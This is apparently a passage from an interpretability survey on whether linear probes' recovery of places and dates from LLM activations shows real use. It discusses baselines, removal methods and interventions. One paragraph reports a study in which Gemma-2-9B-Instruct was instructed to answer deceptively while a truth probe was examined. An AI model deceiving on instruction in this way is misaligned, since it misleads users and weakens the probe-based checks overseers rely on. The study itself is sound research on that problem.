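For world and United States places, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, so Llama-2 adds a lot to what the spelling reveals. The smaller model's raw scores for historical figures and for songs, films and books are almost the same (0.785 and 0.788), but its probes recover 46% of the headroom for the figures and 75% for the works. Garg suggests that the floor for the works is low because no creator appears in both the training and test sets, so spelling cues learned from one artist's titles can't help with another's.

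For New York City, the smaller model's score is below the floor and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error. Borough names and numbers in the entries could account for both scores. This weakens one piece of evidence that preceding text has little influence on recall. Gurnee and Tegmark found that telling the model a place was in New York barely changed the scores, but a probe that relied on borough names and numbers would score about the same with or without the hint, whatever the model recalled.

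Activations that score below the floor may still contain knowledge of the city, if they have also lost some of the spelling information. The method in *Conditional probing* (2021) can detect this by training one probe on the simple features alone and another on the same features plus the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. For New York City, a combined score clearly above 0.33 would show that Llama-2 holds information about the city that the spelling readout lacks.

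### Reading a drop in the score

Suppose that a letter-counting instruction lowered the refitted probe's score for world places from 0.881 to a hypothetical 0.75. The probe would have lost 15% of its raw score, which sounds like good persistence. But with a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, the recovered headroom would fall from

$$\frac{0.881 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{0.75 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.36$$

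Nearly half of what the model had added to the spelling would be gone. (Garg's table has 0.70 rather than 0.69, presumably because of rounding.) If the score fell to 0.61, the probe would still have 69% of its raw score, but a text-only readout could match that score.

$U$ falls by the drop divided by the headroom, so the same drop lowers $U$ less when the headroom is larger. For songs, films and books, a drop of 0.131 would lower the smaller model's $U$ only from 0.75 to 0.59.

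A floor applies only to the strings it was estimated on. The floor for bare names still holds if the same instruction comes before every name and the names are unchanged, but it has to be estimated again if the prompt changes the names. For example, "CAIRO" shares no two-letter sequence with "Cairo", so a readout trained on ordinary names would fail on names in capitals. A readout trained on capitals would probably do about as well as the original, since capitals remove little information. Adding the country, as in "Cairo, Egypt", would raise the floor considerably.

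The features should also include any prompt text that differs from name to name. In "blue ing 47 sofa ; under rit maple kg so Cairo", the extra fragments add noise to the counts, so a floor estimated from the whole string would probably be below 0.61. Some of the drop that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark could therefore come from an input that is harder for any readout to use. When the context contradicts the true location, words such as "northern Norway" indicate the false latitude, so a probe for that latitude needs a floor that includes them.

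A probe's score can fall because the input has become less informative. Garg shows this in small transformers trained to combine the results of several noisy studies. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly in this case, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse at representing the quantity.

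### What ordinary word associations reveal

The spelling floor uses only the names and coordinates in the probe's training set. Ordinary text contains much more information about location, because places in the same region tend to be mentioned with the same languages, institutions and weather. Barenholtz tested how much these associations reveal using static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted ridge probes using Gurnee and Tegmark's split of the names into training and test sets.

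With three public sets of embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), the probes scored 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognize. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", western ones to the names of American universities, and southern ones to words such as "dengue".

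Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found something similar with older models in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021). They predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities and compared each probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. When the probe was a small neural network, its error was lower than the shuffled probe's by 67% with Word2Vec, 42% with GPT-2 and 59% with the best of the other language models. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to model size, since the largest model in that study had about 345 million parameters. The shuffled probe is also much easier to beat than a spelling floor, because shuffling the coordinates destroys the link between spelling and location.

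Averaged word vectors do no better than Garg's letter sequences, which reach 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death. The comparison is uneven, since Garg allowed nonlinear readouts and the word vectors don't cover every name. A readout given both kinds of features would probably score higher than one given either kind alone.

Averaging gives two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate entity vector for each Wikipedia article from the links between articles and the words around those links. The next table compares the methods on the 89% of places and 63% of historical figures that have an entity vector.

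| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude, $R^2$ | Median error, places | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
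| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia in $R^2$ on places, and their $R^2$ for year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's, although no network processes the name. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's. Because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, Pythia must make more very large errors that offset its many close predictions. Reporting only $R^2$ in a persistence study could therefore hide a change from one error pattern to the other.

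For places, Llama-2 closes about half of the gap between the entity vectors' score and a perfect score of 1. For year of death, it closes about a tenth. Barenholtz acknowledges that this comparison is demanding. Each entity vector is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place or person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz uses them to prove that fixed associations can be enough for such scores, not as a fair competitor to the model. All the scores in the table are higher than on the full lists because the names with entity vectors are easier for every method.

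When a prompt is unrelated to location, the model may not recognize that a name refers to a place. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, point out that "Fully" is also the name of a town in Switzerland. They put "Where is" before every name, which marks the name as a place. Without that cue, as in "How many letters are there in Fully?", the model may never identify the town. A probe would then fail to find the town's latitude, but this would not show that the task had suppressed a location the model would otherwise have recalled.

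### Country labels and century labels

A model could also support high probe scores without anything like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility themselves. Suppose that the activations contain a separate feature for each country, $f_c$, which is 1 for places in country $c$ and 0 for all others. A probe can then use the average latitude of each country, $\bar{y}_c$, as its weights:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, f_c$$

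This puts Cairo near the centre of Egypt, about three degrees too far south, and likewise puts every other place near the centre of its country. The model supplies only the country's name, and the coordinates come from the probe's training data.

Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates from the average for its true country. The predictions scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the language models. Knowing each historical figure's century gave a score that rounds to 1.00. He concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century.

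To test for finer detail, he subtracted each country's average from the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. For Llama-2-7B, the correlations within countries were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. The correlations within centuries were 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.05 for GloVe.

But a noisy map or timeline would also give low correlations within groups, because the true values there cover such a small range. Let $g$ be the share of the total variance that lies within groups. If the probe is well calibrated and its errors have nothing to do with the group boundaries, the expected correlation is about

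$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{g}{g + (1 - R^2)/R^2}}$$

For year of death, $g$ is 0.004. The formula gives an expected correlation of 0.12 for Llama-2, which scored 0.78, and 0.10 for Pythia. Both match what Barenholtz measured. For GloVe it gives 0.06. An imprecise timeline would therefore produce this weak ordering within centuries, so the ordering isn't evidence for century labels.

For places, by contrast, Llama-2's measured correlations within countries are 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, well below the 0.48 and 0.42 expected from a uniformly noisy map. Its predictions therefore follow countries more closely than such a map's would, which gives the country-label hypothesis some support.

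Another of Barenholtz's tests counts against the pure form of that hypothesis. He removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, and the probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. A fall of this size was unavoidable, since only 3% to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries. But a new probe on the remaining activations still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, which would not be possible if the activations encoded only country labels. Labels for smaller regions, such as states and provinces, could still explain the result.

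Models' answers also tend to have the right country but the wrong city. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of what language models know about GPS coordinates, 92.7% of predictions missed the city, but 80.4% of those misses still had the right country. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the country 96.8% of the time and the city 23.0% of the time. This makes it less likely that the coarse sorting comes only from how researchers fit probes.

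### Leaving out whole countries and periods

If a probe relies on country labels, it should fail on a country missing from its training set, because it has learned no weight for that label. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time, and did the same with states, boroughs and periods. The error is again the share of other items whose predictions are closer to an item's true place or date than its own prediction is, with chance at 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B.

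| Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century, for historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade, for songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year, for headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubles but is still far below chance. The probes got the relative positions of unseen countries right but not the absolute ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark take as weak evidence that the model has learned geography and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into degrees. They note that features for larger regions could give the same result. For example, a probe trained without Egypt could place it roughly by its similarity to Libya and Sudan. For dates, the error barely increases when a century is unseen. For boroughs,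 the error is close to chance, which is consistent with the high spelling floor for New York City.

Barenholtz left out larger blocks. When a whole continent was missing from the training set, every method did worse than guessing the average location of the test places every time. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a severe test for a linear probe, because most of the Americas, for example, lie farther west than nearly all the places in the training set. The median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees.

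When Barenholtz left out one of five periods, the overall score for year of death was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors. The period from 1600 to 1814 is especially informative because it is far from the average date in the other periods and has training data on both sides. Llama-2's median error there was 97 years, about the same as its 101 years under an ordinary random split, while GloVe's error there was 183 years. Llama-2 therefore has an advantage on unseen periods, even though its $R^2$ on ordinary test names is similar to that of the entity vectors.

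### What the baselines leave open

Llama-2 also does clearly better on places. Its $R^2$ is 0.11 higher than that of the entity vectors (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24), and its typical error is less than a third as large. Llama-2 still scores 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude when reduced to 300 dimensions, so its advantage over word vectors doesn't come from having 4,096 numbers per name instead of 300. The average of Llama-2's stored vectors for all the tokens in a name scores only 0.53 and 0.60, so the advantage doesn't come from combining the parts of a name alone.

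Barenholtz also removed the part of Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the word vectors. This part made up a third or less of the activations' variance, but removing it lowered the probe's scores for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. So the probe depends heavily on structure that the activations share with word associations, and much of that structure is country membership. Llama-2 could have learned this structure from word associations and still use it to locate places.

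Neither baseline measures how activations change with the prompt, and the largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters. A spelling floor measures how much of a score could come from the name, not how much actually does. If a letter-counting instruction lowered the score from 0.881 to 0.61, the remaining 0.61 might come from spelling or from retrieved knowledge in an activation that had lost some of its spelling information. The baselines also don't test whether altering an activation would change the model's output.

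### What a persistence study should report

Garg recommends choosing the simple features before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several sets of increasing richness when no single choice is clearly right. Barenholtz recommends comparing every probe with static embeddings on the same items and describing both the kind and the size of the model's advantage. For persistence, this means reporting the following results for each prompt, in addition to the raw scores of refitted and frozen probes.

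| Result to report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Floor from the characters in the whole prompt | A score that depends on spelling or on words added by the prompt |
| Scores from word vectors and entity vectors | A score that ordinary associations could produce |
| Score from the model's stored token vectors, averaged over the name | Information available before the first layer |
| Gain from adding the activations to the text features | Knowledge that a loss of spelling information would otherwise hide |
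| Median error and correlation within countries | A change from precise locations to country centres |
| Error for countries left out of the probe's training set | Dependence on country labels |

The test set should contain the same names under every prompt. Places in the same country tend to have similar errors, so margins of error should come from resampling whole countries, as in Barenholtz.

Some recent probing studies on other subjects include comparable checks. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports results for the best of four text-only classifiers, tested on the same examples as its probes. *Represented but misread* compares its probes with baselines that use letter sequences, word sequences, simple statistics such as text length, and the average of the stored token vectors. It also keeps whole groups of related texts out of the training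 set.

Barenholtz also suggests testing items whose names point to the wrong location. "Baton Rouge" looks French and "Schaumburg" looks German, but the cities are in Louisiana and Illinois. If a letter-counting instruction moved the probe's predictions for such places towards Europe, the probe would be relying more on spelling and less on what the model had learned about the cities.

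## Whether readable information shows that the model uses it

Suppose a study with all these baselines found that a probe could read Cairo's latitude from the activations of a model counting letters, and that neither spelling nor word associations could explain the probe's score. Some readers would take this as evidence that the model has a general model of the world, and others as proof that a probe's success reveals little about how a model works, but the two conclusions are compatible.

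### Two arguments from one finding

The world-model argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can decode Cairo's latitude while the model counts the letters in "Cairo".
2. Counting letters doesn't require the latitude, so the model did not retrieve it for this task.
3. Information that a model retrieves whatever the task belongs to a general model of the world.
4. Therefore, the model has a general model of the world that includes Cairo's location.

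The decodability argument begins the same way:

1. A probe can decode Cairo's latitude while the model counts the letters in "Cairo".
2. Counting letters doesn't require the latitude, so the latitude doesn't affect the answer.
3. Therefore, a probe can decode information that the model is not using.
4. Therefore, decoding information cannot establish that a model uses it.

The world-model argument is about what the model stores, while the decodability argument is about what drives a particular output. A person spelling "Cairo" doesn't use their knowledge of where the city is, but they still have it.

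The weakest premise of the world-model argument is that information retrieved regardless of the task must belong to a general model of the world. Information can also persist just because no later layer cancels it, and it could be a country label or a list of separate facts. A world model should relate places to one another well enough to answer new questions, such as which of two small towns is further north, and persistence doesn't test this.

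The decodability argument is weakest where it infers that information doesn't affect the answer because the task doesn't require it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier can rely on a property it doesn't need, even when the relevant features alone would give perfect accuracy, if that property is correlated with the correct answers in the training data. To support the premise, a researcher would have to change the encoded latitude and check that the letter count stays the same. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the Cairo example, because one solid case of decodable but unused information is enough to show that a probe score alone can't establish use.

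### Making a property useless for the task

In the best-known case, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The networks were older types that transformers have since replaced. One added up word vectors, and three were BiLSTMs, which read a sentence word by word in both directions.

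Ravichander and colleagues built training sets in which a grammatical property was the same in every example, so it could not help a network tell implication from contradiction. For tense, they kept only the pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, which left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178). For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many pairs from the full collection, where the property varied.

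They then trained probes to recover the property from the networks' sentence vectors, using separate sentences in which the property varied. Guessing would score 50%. The words that reveal the property, such as the verbs for tense, did not overlap between the probes' training and test sentences, so memorizing words could not explain a high score. The table gives the results for the BiLSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. The last two columns are from a repeat that started the networks with random word vectors instead of pretrained GloVe vectors.

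| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

With pretrained GloVe word vectors, making a property useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy only slightly, by at most 2.6 percentage points across the four networks. Replacing them with random vectors lowered accuracy much more, so most of the information about tense had come from the training that produced the GloVe vectors.

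In a letter-counting prompt, pretraining plays the part that GloVe plays here, and it could be the only reason that the activations contain location.

The comparison has limits. Because tense was constant, training did not push the networks to discard it, whereas unneeded facts might interfere with letter counting. Ravichander and colleagues also changed the training data, while a persistence study changes only the prompt. They didn't show that the comparison networks used tense, so the similar scores might mean only that tense matters little in the full collection.

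Ravichander and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a synthetic experiment. They trained a BiLSTM to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". In one version, they inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer and appeared throughout training, so the network could have learned to ignore it. A probe could still tell which strings contained a "c" much more often than chance.

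They also varied the network's size from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that larger networks retain more of the information the task doesn't require. Llama-2 has thousands of entries in each activation, but it also has far more to store than a network that compares two letters.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that suppressing a property would be more informative than decoding it. If a model does just as well without the property, it doesn't need that property for the task.

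### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing turns this idea into a procedure. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They removed the direction that the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common value. If $w$ is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation $a$ gives

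$$a' = a - (w^{\top}a)\,w$$

The study then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how accurately it predicted words. To check that the drop in accuracy came from losing the property, the study also tested removing the same number of random directions.

The model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The table shows five of the six properties tested. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%.

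| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
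| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes recovered phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from BERT's activations did not reduce its accuracy. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy by about a third. Across the six properties, how well a probe recovered a property was essentially uncorrelated with how much accuracy BERT lost when that property was removed. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing grammatical relations did.

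In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, both slightly more than random removal did. So information that was unused when the word was visible was slightly useful when it was hidden. Earlier layers may also have used phrase boundaries, since the information was removed only at the end of the network.

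Removing information can have the most effect at a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a more precise removal method, found that the effect of removing part-of-speech information was concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes recover that information best from earlier layers.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Kumar and colleagues object that removal can damage a model that never used the property. A probe may rely on other features that are correlated with the property, so removing the probe's direction also removes part of those features.

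Imagine that an activation has just two entries. The first, $m$, records how much longer a name is than average, and the second, $p$, records how far north the place lies. The model counts letters using $m$ alone. But northern places in the probe's training list happen to have longer names, so the latitude probe learns the slanted direction $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ instead of $(0,\ 1)$. After the removal, the first entry is

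$$m' = m - 0.6\,(0.6\,m + 0.8\,p) = 0.64\,m - 0.48\,p$$

The letter count now depends on latitude. For a place in the far north with a fairly long name, with $m = 1$ and $p = 2$, the first entry becomes −0.32, which makes the name appear shorter than average. Letter counting gets worse, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using latitude to count letters.

Removing random directions wouldn't reveal this mistake, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly ever affects name length. Elazar and colleagues also give the model the true values of the property and retrain its final part to see whether performance recovers. That wouldn't reveal the mistake in this example either, because a retrained layer that received $p$ could undo the mixing and recover $m$.

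Kumar and colleagues prove that probes can learn slanted directions like this one even when the property's own features separate its values perfectly. They also tested the removal method on classifiers that they had trained not to use a property. One classifier predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property it was trained not to use was the author's gender. When the property and the answers were correlated in the data used for removal, the tweet classifiers had less than 60% accuracy on yes-or-no tasks afterward, and accuracy on natural language inference fell to chance.

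Later removal methods do less damage to other information in the activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT tests and compares the original method with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the differences between the average activations for each value of the property. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

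| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. The newer methods removed far fewer directions (41 instead of 779 for grammatical relations), and targeted removal did more damage than random removal every time. BERT does seem to use these properties, but much less than it appeared to under the original method. For the 12 parts of speech, the loss falls from 21 points to 4.

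More precise removal doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. If longer names tend to belong to northern places, length predicts latitude. Any method that prevents linear probes from predicting latitude must therefore also alter the representation of length. A better safeguard is to choose names whose length is unrelated to latitude. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the removal on a classifier known not to use the property, because its predictions should not change.

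### Recent tests on transformers

Newer work has found the same gap between decoding and use in transformers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a linear probe for truth on its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

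Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did.

Part of this gap arises because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and the probe's own features flipped 8.5%. So the probe's own features had some influence, but their weight in the probe predicted it poorly. A latitude probe could have the same problem if it relied heavily on features that encode the language of a place name but that the model doesn't use to locate the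 place.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the nesting depth, but removing the directions for depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link.

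Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the numbers that determine where the model attends. They found that the directions for depth and distance do help to steer attention, even though the removal result suggests that the model doesn't use them. Removing information can therefore have no effect even when the model uses it, because the model may have another way to get the same result.

A model can also fail to use information that the task needs, as with the grid layouts in Lepori and colleagues' experiments. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

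A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the activations that correspond to objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes read the count well from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. The middle-layer result suggests that a low probe score for Cairo's latitude would not prove that the model doesn't use the latitude.

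Researchers now widely accept that probe scores alone do not show that a model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks compute their outputs, defines mechanistic interpretability to exclude probing by itself but include work that combines probes with interventions.

### What counts as a representation

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state represents something. Harding (2023) gives three for language models, which can be applied to Cairo's latitude:

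- Information: the activation at "Cairo" carries information about the city's latitude.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the activation could be wrong about the latitude.

A probe score tests only whether a model's internal state carries the information. Misrepresentation also matters, because a representation should help explain mistakes as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network with an internal state that tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If the state indicates "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong label, the misrepresentation helps explain the error. Similarly, a model that places Cairo at 50 degrees north might wrongly answer that Cairo is further north than Rome.

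Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. The same activation encoding Cairo's latitude could therefore count as a representation when the model compares cities but not when it counts letters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so weakens the explanations they support. It also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that a representation does not by itself explain success or failure.

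*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets different standards for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant. Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together, and uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. A latitude probe that was trained on bare names and worked unchanged under many prompts would meet a standard similar to uniformity.

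The two arguments about Cairo seem to conflict partly because they leave out the possibility that information is usable but not used. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes between carrying information, having it in a usable form and actually using it. One possible standard for a usable form is that the information can be linearly decoded, but it also has to be available to the rest of the system. Latitude at the name token could meet both conditions in a letter-counting prompt, because later tokens can attend to it. It would then be usable but not used, which is consistent with both arguments.

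Predicted coordinates can match the layout of real cities, but almost anything matches something else under some mapping. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such a match amounts to representation only if the system uses it. On this account, the network's later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the world. The standard example is place cells in a rat's brain, whose pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Models of navigation suggest that the brain uses this pattern to find short routes.

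A language model's activations might match the map only because they match the statistics of text, an explanation that doesn't apply to rats. Williams proposes altering the activations to fit either the map or the text statistics more closely, then checking which change improves the model's performance more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, text may link Australia more strongly with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

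What counts as success depends on training. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when its output is probable, even if false. Training on human feedback can also make truth part of the goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on human feedback can give some models the links to the world that meaning requires, even if they receive only text.

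### Marcus's objection

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark published their results, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the findings but rejected the claim that the language models had learned a world model. He argued mainly that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". One of the published maps puts many North American cities in the Atlantic, and earlier methods had already extracted rough geography from word statistics.

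Marcus also relayed a test suggested by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which is to ask the language model for the distance between a city that the map wrongly puts in the Atlantic and a city that it places correctly. Davis expected that the answer would not reflect the wrong position, and argued that this would show the model is not using the map.

This test could mislead because the map comes from the probe. The language model might represent the city's position accurately, but in a form that the probe converts badly into degrees. A correct distance would then be consistent with the language model using its own representation. Marcus also reports Davis's complaint that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and doesn't wrap around. This too could result from how Gurnee and Tegmark set up the regression.

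A better version of Davis's test would alter the activation, as some researchers have done for geography and dates. If moving a city's represented position east changed the model's distance estimates by about the right amounts, the representation would be affecting the answers rather than only correlating with them. This would answer the causal part of Marcus's objection for questions about distance. The semantic part is harder to test because Marcus wants a model that supports reliable inferences about new questions, and an experiment on distances can't show that the same representation also guides answers about routes, climates or time zones.

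### Three grades of use

Interventions can distinguish three levels of use. Suppose a researcher changes only the latitude in the activation at "Cairo", so that the city appears to be in northern Norway. The table shows what should happen to two answers.

| Grade of use | "Is Cairo further north than Rome?" | "How many letters are there in Cairo?" |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | No change | No change |
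| Used only when the task calls for it | Changes to yes | No change |
| Used even when it should not matter | Changes to yes | May change |

A probe could get the same score at the name token in all three cases. The letter-counting prompt alone can't distinguish the first two grades either, so testing whether the model uses latitude also requires a task that depends on it.

Phrase boundaries in BERT are the closest example of information that a model never uses, since removing them from the last layer did no harm when the word was visible. But removing them caused a small loss when the word was hidden, so "never" is hard to justify. Researchers can test only some tasks, layers and methods of removal, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of use that their first method had missed.

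Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) on questions about capital cities as an example of information that models use when the task calls for it. When asked for the capital of Poland, the models first reached a state that would have produced the answer "Poland". A later layer then added a vector that changed the answer to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the models processed other countries pushed the answer for China towards "Beijing" and the answer for Somalia towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The task determines whether the model turns a country into its capital. But the experiment does not show that the link between country and capital goes unused during unrelated tasks, so it supports only half of the definition.

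Kumar and colleagues give an example of information that affects a model's answer when it shouldn't. Natural language inference requires comparing the meanings of two sentences, but in a popular dataset for this task, sentences with words such as "nobody" and "never" are often labelled as contradictions. Classifiers trained on it in the ordinary way relied partly on these words because the shortcut worked often enough in training. As a result, they did worse on pairs where negation and contradiction did not go together.

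Location could act as a similar shortcut. If essays from some cities got higher marks in the training data, a model might grade identical essays differently depending on where the writer lived. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* reports that countries turned up in unrelated answers, but this doesn't show that the model used stored geography, because it could have copied the names from the prompt. To show that, a researcher would have to change the location represented inside the model while leaving the name in the prompt unchanged.

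## Experiments that alter spatial and temporal representations

Researchers commonly change a model's representation of a place or date by fixing one neuron at a chosen value, moving an activation along a probe's direction, or copying an activation from one prompt into another. All three methods need a control, because almost any large change to an activation alters the output. Researchers have almost always used these methods on prompts about places or dates.

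### Fixing a neuron at a chosen value

Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream through its input weights, computes a single number, multiplies its output weights by that number and adds the result back to the residual stream. If $a_i$ is the number that neuron $i$ computes and $v_i$ is its list of output weights, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, v_i$$

Fixing the neuron at a value $c$ changes its contribution to the residual stream by $(c - a_i)\,v_i$, and the later layers then run as usual. The neuron's activation no longer depends on the text, so it adds the same vector, $c\,v_i$, at every token.

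Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Some of these neurons were fairly good probes by themselves. The activations of neuron L19.3610, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The neuron's weights came only from training on next-token prediction, so at least one part of the model responds to dates much as the probe does.

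They then gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the decade digit. Fixing neuron L19.3610 at a range of values on all tokens could change the model's prediction for each of the three works they tested (a famous song, a film and a book). They compared the results with those for nine other neurons in the same layer.

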